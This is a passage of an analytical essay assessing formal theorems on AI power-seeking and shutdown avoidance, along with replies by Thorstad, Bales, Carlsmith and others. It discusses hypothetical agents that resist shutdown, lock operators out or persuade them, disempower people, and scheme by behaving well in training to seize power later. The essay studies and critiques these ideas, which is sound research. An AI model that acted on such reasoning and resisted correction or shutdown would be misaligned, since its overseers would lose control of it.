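On the EA Forum, Ofer said that the theorems may not apply when the map contains loops. The final version handles many loops, and its main example has some. But an agent that alternates between two states spends half its time in each, and no relabelling can make this match settling in a single state. As Ofer also pointed out, the theorem still does not apply if only the less powerful side of a fork has a three-state loop in which the agent can never stop, even if the other side has a thousand places to settle.

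Ofer also said that the theorems do not apply in states from which the agent can take a reversible action. This is too strong for the final version, where the shutdown result requires only that shutdown itself be irreversible. The result therefore still applies to an agent that can move freely between rooms beforehand.

The objection does succeed against the fork principle when neither action leads to shutdown. If the agent can undo one action and then take the other, the two actions do not lead to separate sets of outcomes. Reversible steps also make little difference to a patient agent's formal power. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, two states the agent can move between in one step differ in formal power by at most 0.01.

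#### Randomness

Ofer's most damaging objection is that the theorems formally allow randomness, but their condition can fail when it is present. If a ghost in Pac-Man moves at random, a player who is about to be eaten can be certain of reaching a particular game-over screen, but a player who escapes cannot guarantee any particular ending. The escaping player's long-run patterns are therefore all mixtures of endings, and none of them matches the certainty of the immediate loss.

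The same thing happens in the hallway if its doors are unreliable. Suppose each door leads to the intended room 90 per cent of the time and to each of the other two 5 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the four final rewards are 3, 2, 1 and −1,000. If the −1,000 is in any of the rooms, every door carries at least a 5 per cent risk of it, so a patient agent should shut down. It should therefore shut down in 18 of the 24 arrangements, the reverse of the original count.

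Turner says in the AXRP interview that a tiny change to the environment should not make the theorems useless, and that a slightly weaker conclusion probably survives. This seems right for rewards of ordinary size. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the unreliable doors raise the chance that shutdown is best only from 25 to about 29 per cent. But the result is no longer guaranteed for every orbit, and that guarantee made it independent of assumptions about the distribution of goals. In their final version, Turner and colleagues concede that irregular randomness can make the condition hard to satisfy, and they leave "almost similar" sets of options to future work.

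### How the environment is drawn

The count also depends on which situations the modeller treats as separate states. If the three rooms were a single state, shutdown would be best in half of the arrangements instead of a quarter. The theorems do not determine which way of dividing situations into states is correct.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, used Pac-Man to illustrate this problem to Turner. If the final screen shows the score or the state of the board, the game can end in many different ways, and a player who stays alive can still reach most of them. If every game ends on the same blank screen, staying alive doesn't make more endings available. Turner agreed that in the second case agents that maximise average reward would not necessarily tend to stay alive. He also agreed with Filan's suggestion that such agents were therefore a bad model of how smart agents would behave, and proposed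 looking at agents that discount the future slightly.

Thorstad bases an objection on the same feature. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state represents a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the reasoning that counted against shutdown now counts in favour of entering Dreamland. For example, if a patient agent could settle in any of ten dream states or any of the three rooms, the best reward would be in Dreamland in 10 out of 13 cases.

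Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with two unattractive replies. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could make AI systems safe by giving them a Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would regard all the dream states as much the same. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second reply, but points out that defenders who make it must give up the assumption behind the original count, that an agent's rewards are equally likely to fall on any state.

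Turner has suggested elsewhere that the choice of map is not arbitrary, because the way an agent encodes its observations and actions determines which states its model contains. This would rule out a map that someone drew just to get a particular answer, but it would not show that the agent's goals are equally likely to favour each state on the correct map.

In another exchange, Ofer proposed adding a complete record of the agent's past actions to every state, so that different histories never lead to the same state. If the agent also has the same number of actions available at every turn, each state has an equally large tree of possible futures. With independent random rewards, all states then have the same formal power, and the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears.

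Turner accepted the mathematics and agreed that most goals in such an environment would not favour any particular kind of action. Ofer thought the record was not special, since security camera footage could serve the same purpose. Turner answered that the record would keep logging the agent's choices even after the agent was destroyed. A destroyed robot cannot affect what a camera films, so using a camera would restore the usual reasons for avoiding destruction.

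Turner also argued that the goals people would actually give an AI system are highly structured, not random preferences over complete records of its actions. This is plausible but is an assumption about goals, and the count over rearrangements was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

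## From optimal policies to trained agents

The counts over rearranged rewards all concern optimal policies, which collect the most reward possible. Training rarely produces such policies. Reinforcement learning, the standard way of training an agent with rewards, adjusts a neural network so that actions that led to reward become more likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that in complex environments even superhuman learned policies are "rarely optimal". They expect their main conclusions to carry over to learned policies, but they don't prove it.

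A trained policy also need not aim at reward. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching room A, which is always behind the first door on the left. An agent that learned to look for room A will collect the same reward as one that learned to take the first door on the left. They will behave differently only if someone moves the room. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, similarly distinguishes the function that training rewards from the function, if any, that the trained system optimises internally.

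Turner came to accept this distinction too. The 2021 abstract by Turner and colleagues describes agents pursuing "the objectives we specify for them". A later revision changes this to "their objectives", which drops the assumption that an agent's goal is the reward function its designers wrote. But the theorems still don't explain how an agent gets its goal. As Thorstad points out, the model includes neither learning nor a training environment.

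### Replacing optimality with retargetability

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli show that the earlier proof depends on being able to redirect the agent's choice by swapping rewards, not on the agent choosing the best option. They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its parameters in this way can point it at different outcomes.

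The definition compares two sets of outcomes, A and B. Write p(A | θ) for the probability that the procedure picks an outcome in A when its parameters are θ, which might be a utility function or a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a rearrangement φ such that

whenever p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), p(B | φ·θ) > p(A | φ·θ).

In other words, the same rearrangement turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.

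Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end in three ways. A nearby ghost eats the player at once, or the player escapes and ends up with either a cherry or an apple. An agent assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings in some order and picks the one it values most. The swapping argument from the hallway example works here too. If an assignment leads to the ghost, swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's gives an assignment that leads to the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's gives one that leads to the apple. No two ghost assignments produce the same fruit assignment, so at least twice as many assignments lead to fruit as to the ghost. In general, if n swaps turn assignments that lead to outcome A into ones that lead to a set of outcomes B, again without overlap, at least n times as many assignments lead to B as to A.

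The argument doesn't require the agent to pick its favourite ending. An agent that always picks the ending it values least also avoids the ghost in four of the six settings. An agent that picks at random among the endings worth at least 5 is certain to get fruit in two settings and has an even chance of getting it in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli prove a version of the result for every procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that picks the ghost whatever its parameters are, because such a procedure is not retargetable.

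The theorem even covers an agent that ignores its parameters and picks an ending at random, because two of the three endings require it to survive. Pressing buttons at random, by contrast, would probably get the player killed. Turner and Tadepalli compare the two cases to driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. An agent can therefore be far from optimal, but it must be competent enough to reach the outcomes that different parameters would point it to.

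### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the idea with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. They reason about the game but do not run an experiment.

Turner and Tadepalli begin with the player's first move, for which there are five options. If rewards depend only on that move, at least four times as many reward settings favour one of the other moves as favour climbing down. If rewards instead depend on where the player ends up, and the player will die unless it climbs down, most settings favour climbing down. The same counting method therefore gives opposite predictions about the same move, depending on whether rewards are attached to actions or outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli find retargetability over outcomes both more worrying and more useful in practice than retargetability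 over actions.

Turner and Tadepalli then consider learning algorithms that receive a reward for the items the player holds at the end. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room however the items are valued, so it is not retargetable in this respect. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. If it stays in the first room because the key there is worth more, swapping the values of the key and the sword will make it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli also allow the player to finish with both items, in which case the best policy is to leave whenever both values are positive. In both cases, the agent leaves because its designers rewarded something outside the room.

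Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that the step from this game to real AI systems is partly speculation. They speculate that more impressive algorithms are often more retargetable, that highly capable agents may come to optimise goals they represent internally, and that different reward functions would instil different goals. They conclude that, if so, advanced training would produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward function. They state that their results "do not prove" that people will build unaligned agents that seek power over the world.

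Applying the theorem to a particular system would first require evidence that its training procedure is retargetable between the outcomes in question. Turner has suggested testing this in simulation by training agents on many different reward functions. Turner also gives imitation as an example of a method that a utility function cannot retarget, so the theorem would not cover a language model trained only to imitate human text.

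One would also need a reason to think that the developers' actual reward function is typical of its rearrangements. Developers can change the function if tests go badly. If they can point a procedure at many outcomes, they can also point it at a harmless one.

### Ngo's objection and Turner's concession

In a discussion on LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo told Turner that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. He argued that the optimal policy for a human would probably include being born with an arbitrarily large amount of knowledge, and that we can't learn how people actually behave from that. He compared an optimal policy to a cheat sheet listing the best move in every situation, which would let someone play perfectly without being skilful.

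Turner replied that people often train agents with algorithms that provably converge on the optimal policy, and that it makes sense to understand the ideal case first, as physicists might start with a simplified model. Ngo answered that the proofs don't cover the neural networks people use in practice, and that some simplified models leave people understanding less than before. Turner then argued that if avoiding shutdown serves most goals better, a very smart but suboptimal agent could work this out too.

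Ngo also objected that instrumental convergence concerns the goals an agent has learned and what it does with them after training. Those goals might look very different from reward functions. For example, training might be good at producing agents that follow rules and bad at producing agents that plan toward outcomes. Agents trained on almost any reward function could then perform well without developing the usual instrumental goals. Turner agreed that this was important, but remained "highly skeptical" that the theory was making people's reasoning worse.

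Turner later added a note to the discussion saying that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies, and that failing to listen was "a serious error" that had made Turner's work much less impactful. So Turner no longer thinks that optimal policies for a reward function are a good model of trained agents. He has also said that the 2021 paper "super strongly" makes the mistake of treating reward as the agent's goal, and that the 2022 paper makes it to a lesser degree.

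Turner did not withdraw the mathematics, and in the same note he says the theorems are still interesting when applied to an agent's internal utility function, one defined over the concepts the agent uses to plan. When he presented the 2022 paper, he said it was informative about agents that choose actions because they care about the results, and he thought it might apply to realistic training. He has since become more critical of both papers because he now rejects using counts of possible goals to predict which goals an agent will have.

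### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, add training to the model. They divide states into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action is the best one in every visited state. The agent may have learned any goal in this set, since they all fit its behaviour in training.

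In one example, researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun by rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit this training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramár then place a trained agent in a new situation where one action shuts it down and the others lead to further new states. Some of those states are recurrent, meaning the agent can keep returning to them. Unlike in the 2021 paper, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, an agent that enters a room on the next turn and stays there collects a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 times the room's reward. Shutdown can therefore be optimal only if its reward is at least ten times the room's.

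If a goal makes shutdown optimal, swapping the rewards of shutdown and the room produces a new goal under which the agent should go to the room. Krakovna and Kramár conclude that the new goal fits the training just as well as the old one, because neither reward was tested in training. If n recurrent states allow such a swap, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals make the agent avoid shutdown.

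With three rooms, the guaranteed share is three-quarters. The true share equals this if one of the four places has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. If the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, no arrangement favours shutdown, because a single reward of 4 is worth less than ten turns with a reward of 3.

Krakovna and Kramár list six simplifying assumptions that they would like future work to relax or investigate.

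| Assumption | Why the argument needs it |
|---|---|
| The agent learns a goal | Otherwise it has no reward function to act on in the new situation |
| Training picks the goal at random from the compatible set | This turns a share of goals into a probability |
| There are finitely many states and actions | The proof counts rearrangements |
| Rewards are never negative | Staying active then never costs the agent anything |
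| The agent gives enough weight to later rewards | Repeated visits to a state can then outweigh a single reward for shutdown |
| The agent cannot get from the new situation back to any state it visited in training | Training has then left open all the rewards ahead of it |

The assumption about negative rewards matters a great deal. If the four rewards are −1, −2, −3 and −4 and γ is still 0.9, the agent's discounted return is at least −4 if it shuts down and at most −10 if it stays in even the best room, so it should shut down in all 24 arrangements. Negative rewards are also common in practice, because designers often give an agent a small penalty each turn to make it finish quickly.

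The proof seems to need another, unlisted assumption that the agent could not have reached the new states during training. Suppose it could have entered an unfamiliar room at any time but always went to room A. If it was acting optimally for its goal, that goal cannot give the unfamiliar room an enormous reward. Some swaps would then produce goals that no longer fit the training. The assumption holds in CoinRun, where the player cannot move the coin, but may not hold for an agent that trains in a large open environment.

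#### Choosing a goal at random

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects mainly to the assumption that every goal compatible with an agent's training is equally likely. Suppose an agent has learned not to steal but has never come across an unattended albino snake. On this assumption, it is at least as likely to steal the snake as to walk away, and adding more ways to misbehave makes walking away even less likely. Thorstad argues that current systems learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases, so a system that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

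CoinRun partly supports this reply. By the formal definition, the compatible set includes goals that reward reaching any arbitrary place in the new levels, such as a random ledge. The agent ran to the end of the level, which had always coincided with reward, rather than acting as if it had picked one of these arbitrary goals. But the end of the level was still the wrong feature, so an agent that learns general features may not learn the intended ones. For example, an agent that had seen shutdown only at the end of finished tasks might not accept it halfway through one.

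Thorstad also notes that Krakovna and Kramár do not argue that such situations are common, or that an agent avoiding shutdown in them would cause a catastrophe. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats their theorem as support for concern about shutdown, but concedes that Krakovna and Kramár move the idealisation from optimality to compatibility with training "rather than discharging it". It also concedes that whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as undesirable is an open empirical question.

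Predicting what a particular system will do would require evidence that it has a goal in the relevant sense and that the shutdown decision is unlike anything in its training. A system trained to comply with many kinds of shutdown request might not meet the second condition. The prediction would also require knowing which of the compatible goals the system's training favours.

### Later formal work

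*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) starts from an agent that does not resist shutdown and studies how fragile this behaviour is. It models shutdown as a set of "safe states" that the agent cannot leave once it enters them.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) deals more directly with what an agent learns. It allows the trained policy to be only nearly optimal. If situations that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute are rare enough in training, at least one nearly optimal policy will pursue the substitute after deployment and fall short on the intended goal. The paper also proves that training is robust to this problem if it minimises the agent's worst shortfall from the best achievable result instead of maximising its average reward. The theorems concern substitute goals in general, whether or not they involve power.

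*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for rewriting a goal so that an agent pursuing it will accept changes to the goal. Under a stated condition, the agent can still do the original task just as well. Some goals that the agent might mistakenly learn from the rewritten version also give it no reason to interfere with changes. This suggests that designers can influence which goals are compatible with the training, so most of those goals need not favour resistance.

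Tarsney's 2025 results are more general than the theorems about Markov decision processes, but they concern what is useful to an agent that already has goals. None of this work calculates how likely training is to produce each of the goals that fit the data.

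## Whether formal power is power over people

If training did produce agents that behave as the 2021 theorems describe, they would keep their options open and, if patient enough, avoid shutdown. People would have reason to fear such agents only if they did this at people's expense. The theorems can't show that they would, because the model includes only one agent, its environment and a reward function, with no measure of what happens to anyone else.

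Thorstad calls this kind of gap premise shifting. In his reconstruction, the argument for catastrophe depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power or something similar to the point of catastrophe. He argues that the 2021 paper establishes a different claim and does little to connect the two.

Turner and colleagues only conjecture a connection between formal power and power over people. They suggest that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources, "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but concede that they "do not yet formally understand if, when, or why" agents seeking formal power tend to disempower others. So there is a gap between the formal results and claims about power over people, though Thorstad may have misdescribed it.

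### Thorstad's reading of the theorem

Thorstad thinks the result most naturally supports a premise he calls Shutdown Avoidance, the claim that an agent whose goals, if achieved, would permanently disempower humanity will probably resist attempts to shut it down. On this reading, the theorem helps only at a late stage of the argument. It counters the objection that we could simply switch off a system that was trying to take over, but it gives no reason to expect any system to try.

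The theorem doesn't fit this reading, because it has no condition about humanity. In the hallway example, a patient agent goes to one of the rooms in three-quarters of the arrangements, whatever the rooms contain. The theorem doesn't even imply Shutdown Avoidance, because it counts whole orbits and gives no figure for a selected group of goals within them, such as those that would disempower humanity. Shutdown Avoidance also hardly needs a theorem, since an optimal agent will stay on if it can achieve its goal only by staying on.

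Thorstad's reading has some basis in the paper's discussion, which imagines designers trying to deactivate an agent that has begun to misbehave. But misbehaviour can be much milder than an attempt to disempower humanity, and the theorem applies equally to an agent that has behaved perfectly. Thorstad's 2024 paper describes the result more accurately, listing it among results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown that do not extend to seeking power.

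Correcting the reading changes the result's role in the argument. If most goals, including harmless ones, give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, then even an agent with a harmless goal might have a reason to take away people's ability to shut it down. This would be an argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, whereas Thorstad's reading assumes it. He accepts that such an argument would work if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown.

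The charge of premise shifting still holds after the correction, because the theorem doesn't show that agents would see things that way. An agent might avoid shutdown by working so well that nobody wants to switch it off, by persuading its operators not to, or by locking them out of the control room. The shutdown result concerns agents that care only about their average reward over an endless future. If all these methods lead to the same final states, such an agent has no preference among them. Turner and colleagues write that these agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible", but this describes an agent that persuades its operators as well as one that uses force.

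Disempowering people would have an advantage if it gave the agent more states to settle in. Suppose an agent can work alongside people and settle in any of four states, or overpower them and settle in any of eight others. If the twelve states all have different rewards, a patient agent does best by overpowering people in two-thirds of the ways to assign those rewards. If the numbers of states are swapped, it does best by working with people in two-thirds. The theorem applies to both cases but doesn't show which is more like the real world. Thorstad cites Gallow's suggestion that disempowering people might close off options, because it would leave an agent with fewer others to interact with.

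### Power to do things and power over people

A state's formal power is the average, over many reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there. Thorstad points out that an agent might want to be in a good position to achieve its goals so that it can benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. For example, an agent that runs an ambulance service would gain formal power from a second road to the hospital, and its patients would be better off too.

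In the 2024 paper, Thorstad adds that an agent could even seek power by shutting itself down, if it regards shutdown as best. This is true only if the average is restricted to goals like the agent's own. With random rewards, the hallway has more formal power than shutdown, so the same agent gives up formal power by shutting down. Either way, formal power does not measure what happens to people.

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates the power to do things from power over others. He treats instrumental convergence as a claim about the power to do things, which one party can often gain without anyone else losing it. Formal power is also the power to do things. Anyone who concludes that people would lose power has to say what they would lose, and Bales describes three possibilities.

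| Form of disempowerment | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | AI systems have illegitimate power over people | A system forces people to work for it |
| Incapacitation | People lose the ability to build flourishing lives | A system takes the land and energy that people need for food and shelter |
| Disenfranchisement | Humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation | People keep control of the Earth while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy |

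The word "illegitimate" matters because power over people can be harmless. Bales borrows Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, who tells the players how to train and where to play, with their consent and for their benefit.

Thorstad says it is not obvious that the theorems show people are likely to be dominated, incapacitated or disenfranchised. He could have made a stronger claim, because an agent that enters the hallway instead of shutting down has not done any of these things to anyone.

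Extremely high formal power might still involve a kind of domination. Bales notes that on some views a system can dominate people merely by being able to control them, even if it never does. With random rewards, a patient agent has the highest possible formal power only if it can reach every state and stay there. If people obey the agent in some of those states, it could bring about their obedience whenever it chose. But the theorems only compare larger sets of options with smaller ones, and don't show that agents will get near the maximum.

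#### What would connect the two

Bales describes two ways AI systems with a lot of power to do things could disempower people. One is by seeking control over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from shutting the systems down or building rivals. Turner and colleagues leave out this step from having power to do things to disempowering people.

For a system to take power over people, it would have to be strong enough to control them but not so strong that it had nothing to fear from them and no use for their work. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone and says it might not exist. The danger is also greatest if force works better than trade, but a system that used force would risk retaliation from people, who might have other AI systems on their side.

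The other route is that AI systems might take resources people need, or change the world in ways that make it harder to live in. This could happen even if people posed no threat and had nothing to offer. Bales thinks severe harm of this kind is much more likely if some systems have broadly-scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales. A stock-trading system has such a goal if it aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. A system that only has to advise on one trade in the next minute has little use for the world's resources.

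The agents in the shutdown result have some of these features, since they care about an endless future and, being optimal, get as much reward as they can. Turner and colleagues' conjecture about resources is therefore more plausible for them than for agents in general. But the theorem assumes that agents care about an endless future, so it gives no reason to expect that real systems will.

Turner has also written that the danger depends on an agent's surroundings. His post *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes* describes a universe divided into halves, with a person in one and an AI system in the other. The system could then seek power without taking any from the person. Turner expects that in a shared world, agents who seek power without concern for others will "tend to push others down after a certain point". This is plausible if they compete for the same limited resources,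 but the theorems don't establish it.

### Dreamland

Thorstad's second objection is that the threat may be easy to remove. He says an argument for existential risk has to identify a durable threat, one without an easy fix. He uses Dreamland, his closed network of harmless sheep-counting states, to question whether the theorem identifies one.

Suppose Dreamland has nine states and the hallway still leads to three rooms. If the highest reward is equally likely to be in any of the twelve places, it is in Dreamland 75 per cent of the time. This exactly reverses the original count, which favoured the rooms.

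Dreamland also has more formal power than the hallway. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the best of nine rewards averages 9/10 per turn, compared with 3/4 for the best of three. So an agent that will count sheep forever has more formal power than one that can still choose among the rooms, even though it can never affect anything outside Dreamland and so has no power over people.

In Thorstad's own version, the alternatives are two rooms. He points out that a large enough Dreamland would contain a copy of the options in either room. It follows that, at any discount rate, entering Dreamland is optimal at least as often as entering the left room for most reward functions, and the same holds for the right room. He infers that most agents could be induced to count sheep, but this conclusion requires a larger Dreamland than his argument provides.

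But Dreamland could be more likely than either room to contain the best final state, and still be less likely than the two rooms combined. For example, if Dreamland had four final states and each room had three, the best of the ten would be in Dreamland only 40 per cent of the time. Thorstad can repair the argument by adding more dream states.

#### The dilemma

Thorstad concludes that if defenders of the theorem accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then designers have an easy fix and the threat would not last.

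If defenders say instead that an agent would value all the dream states about equally, they are no longer simply counting states. If the nine dream states always had the same reward, they would count as one, and the chance that Dreamland was best would fall to 25 per cent. But defenders would then also have to ask which differences between the rooms the agent cares about. If it saw no important difference between the three rooms either, the chance would rise to 50 per cent.

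Thorstad makes Dreamland sound like an easier fix than it is. With nine dream states and three rooms, a quarter of the arrangements still lead to a room, and reducing this to 1 per cent would take 297 dream states. A real system could settle in far more than three places, so its Dreamland would have to be much larger.

In the model, Dreamland also lasts forever, whereas a real one would run on a computer that people could unplug. An agent that wanted to stay there forever might therefore start by securing its electricity supply. Although Dreamland is impractical as a safety measure, it shows that adding harmless states can reverse the count. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the count as a forecast of what AI systems will do.

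#### How many states shutdown has

The best reply to Dreamland is Turner's argument, in his 2021 post *MDPs are not subjective*, that the agent's encoding and surroundings, not the modeller, determine the number of states. Some people had told him that an apparent dead end might be a million different states that look alike to us, in which case most agents should head for it. Turner says he used to agree that the theorems depended on such subjective choices.

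Turner now rejects this view. In Pac-Man, for example, someone might suggest that being caught by the red ghost leads to 5 googolplex different endings. He calls this "both falsifiable and false", because the game's encoding doesn't contain that many versions of the ending for a reward function to distinguish.

Turner's reply answers anyone who tries to escape the shutdown result by redescribing an ordinary off switch as nine states. But Thorstad proposes that designers build a different environment, and the reply doesn't rule that out. Turner concedes that if there really were so many distinguishable endings, optimal policies "really would tend to 'die' immediately".

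So Turner accepts that, for optimal policies, most agents would enter Dreamland. This is consistent with the theorem, which always depended on the map. But it means the theorem supports no general prediction about shutdown until someone specifies how the system encodes its surroundings, which designers can influence.

An accurate map might also have more than one shutdown state. Suppose a robot can arrange the furniture in a room in three ways, and each state includes both the arrangement and whether the robot is on or off. There are six final states, and the robot is off in three of them. If each of the six is equally likely to be the best, a patient robot should end up off half the time. But it should shut down immediately only one time in six, when the best state is the one where it is off and the furniture is as it is now. It would often accept shutdown once it had finished, but would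 usually resist interruption.

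## Whether counting goals predicts the goals an agent will have

Suppose a modeller had the correct map for a future AI system, and most ways of placing rewards on it favoured avoiding shutdown. Predicting what the system will do would still take a further argument:

1. Most possible goals give an agent a reason to gain or keep power.
2. We do not know which goal training will produce.
3. So a trained agent will probably have a reason to gain or keep power.

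This is a counting argument. The theorems support the first premise if "most" is taken in their technical sense, and few people would deny the second. But the conclusion also depends on how likely training is to produce each goal. Counting arguments usually assume the principle of indifference, which is that possibilities should get equal probability if we have no reason to favour any of them.

The assumption makes a large difference. In the hallway example, a patient agent shuts down 25 per cent of the time if all 24 arrangements of rewards are equally likely. If training makes each of the 6 arrangements that favour shutdown 27 times as likely as each of the others, the agent shuts down 90 per cent of the time, even though the theorem is still true.

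### Permuted values

Thorstad objects to predicting an agent's goals from a count of possible goals. He imagines an agent in an environment from the 2021 paper, which has a shutdown state, a starting state, and a left and a right room with three states each. The agent values these eight states, in that order, at (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1), so it prefers to shut down. Swapping the first and last values gives (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3), and an agent with these values would prefer the right room. Swapping the first and fourth instead gives (2, 0, 0, 3, 2, 0, 1, 1), and an agent with these values would prefer the left room. Most rearrangements would make an agent prefer one of the rooms, but they don't affect what this agent does, because it acts on the values it has.

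A defender could answer that the count is about which agents we are likely to get. Thorstad considers this reading, on which an agent that favours shutdown does so by luck, because a slightly different design or training environment could easily have given it rearranged values. If so, many of the agents we train will avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that we cannot use a model that leaves out training to work out which rearrangements could easily have come about.

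Thorstad illustrates this with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. With different parents, genes and upbringing he might have had the opposite values, but he doesn't think this could easily have happened. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four actions make a crime the best choice. This is the same share as in the hallway example, but adding crimes to the list hardly makes Thorstad more likely to commit one.

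The example shows that counting goals can be a very poor way to predict an agent's goals when something has shaped its values. But we can be confident about Thorstad because we already know a lot about how people turn out. Developers have no such record for systems more capable than any they have trained before. The example therefore undermines the forecast that such systems will seek power, but it doesn't support the forecast that they won't.

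### What designers would choose

In the 2024 paper, Thorstad also criticizes the theorems for designer neutrality, meaning that they assume very little about the people who build AI systems. Turner and colleagues show that rearranging a desirable reward function produces many undesirable ones, but designers do not choose reward functions by rearranging them at random. Thorstad says we want to know what is likely given the choices designers will make. A count that ignores those choices shows at most that designers should use some judgment. He allows that choosing a good reward function may be difficult, but says this needs a separate argument.

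Thorstad also considers an agent that is uncertain about its own reward function. Such an agent already weighs the possible reward functions by their probabilities when it decides what to do, so it has no further reason to worry about rearrangements. The count therefore matters only as a claim about how agents acquire their goals.

The charge is fair against anyone who bases a forecast on the 2021 theorems alone. But good judgment about rewards may not be enough, since the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal even though its reward was correct. Thorstad's 2026 paper addresses this problem more directly because its argument relies on the agent's ability to learn values as well as on the choice of training environment.

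### Counting only goals that fit the training

Carlsmith argues that counting all possible goals leaves out the selection that training applies. He uses a comparison from Ben Garfinkel: most arrangements of car parts are not a working car, but it doesn't follow that nobody can build one. A better argument would count only the goals that survive this selection.

Carlsmith sets out such an argument in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith calls a system that does this a schemer. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins within an episode, the period over which training pushes the model to get results. The argument has four steps:

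1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward. It could want gold coins, something that closely accompanies them, or reward itself.
2. A schemer could have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, such as making paperclips or staples for all time. It would collect gold coins during training because this helps it gain power later.
3. So there are more schemers that get high reward than non-schemers that do.
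4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

This argument answers the comparison with car parts. A factory can test whether a car runs, but a schemer would pass the developers' tests.

The argument for scheming also depends on instrumental convergence, the premise that many long-term goals make gaining power worthwhile. The counting argument for power-seeking is meant to establish something close to that premise. A system can seek power without ever having schemed, for example if a new situation brings out a goal that training never tested.

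Carlsmith does not fully accept the fourth step. If Bob eats out in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we can't be confident that he ate Chinese food, because he may prefer Mexican. Similarly, training may favour non-schemers as a class, however many kinds of schemer are possible. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every non-schemer-like goal. If each step of training can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to offset that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million steps.

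Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy counting argument", which is that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so without a reason to think training will avoid them, we should take the possibility seriously. Carlsmith admits that this is "not especially principled", and estimates the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed models capable of it.

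#### Reasons training might avoid schemers

One reason to doubt that the count predicts an agent's goals is that a schemer's goal could drift during training. If any long-term goal leads a schemer to behave identically in training, which is why the count is so large, then training does nothing to hold its particular goal in place. The schemer could end up gaining power for a goal it no longer has. Carlsmith credits this objection to Katja Grace and considers it a real problem for the idea that scheming protects a model's goals.

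Scheming also requires extra reasoning. In a rough calculation, *Scheming AIs* estimates that a simpler goal would save a schemer at most a millionth of a large model's parameters, while working out that it should behave well in training might use a thousandth of the computation available for each input. Carlsmith guesses that the extra computation matters more than the saved parameters, though the numbers are only illustrative. This reasoning is more informative than counting goals because it concerns what training rewards.

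### The overfitting analogy

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope think even the hazy argument fails. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), they construct a parallel argument about overfitting, which happens when a model fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new examples, while an overfitted network can do almost anything with them. By this reasoning, there are more ways to overfit than to generalise, so we should expect networks to overfit.

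Belrose and Pope test this reasoning on a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trained on only 992 problems. A function chosen at random from all those that fit the training problems would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting each new problem right. But the trained network generalised to new problems. Larger networks can represent even more functions that generalise badly, yet they usually generalise better than smaller ones.

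Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new examples. The parameters of these networks were often close to those of networks that generalise well, yet ordinary training somehow avoids the bad solutions.

#### The principle of indifference

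Belrose and Pope trace both arguments to the principle of indifference. It works for dice because people make dice to land equally often on each side. It fails for a die's exact orientation, since dice almost never come to rest on a corner. If we divide the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't", the principle gives everything a probability of 50 per cent.

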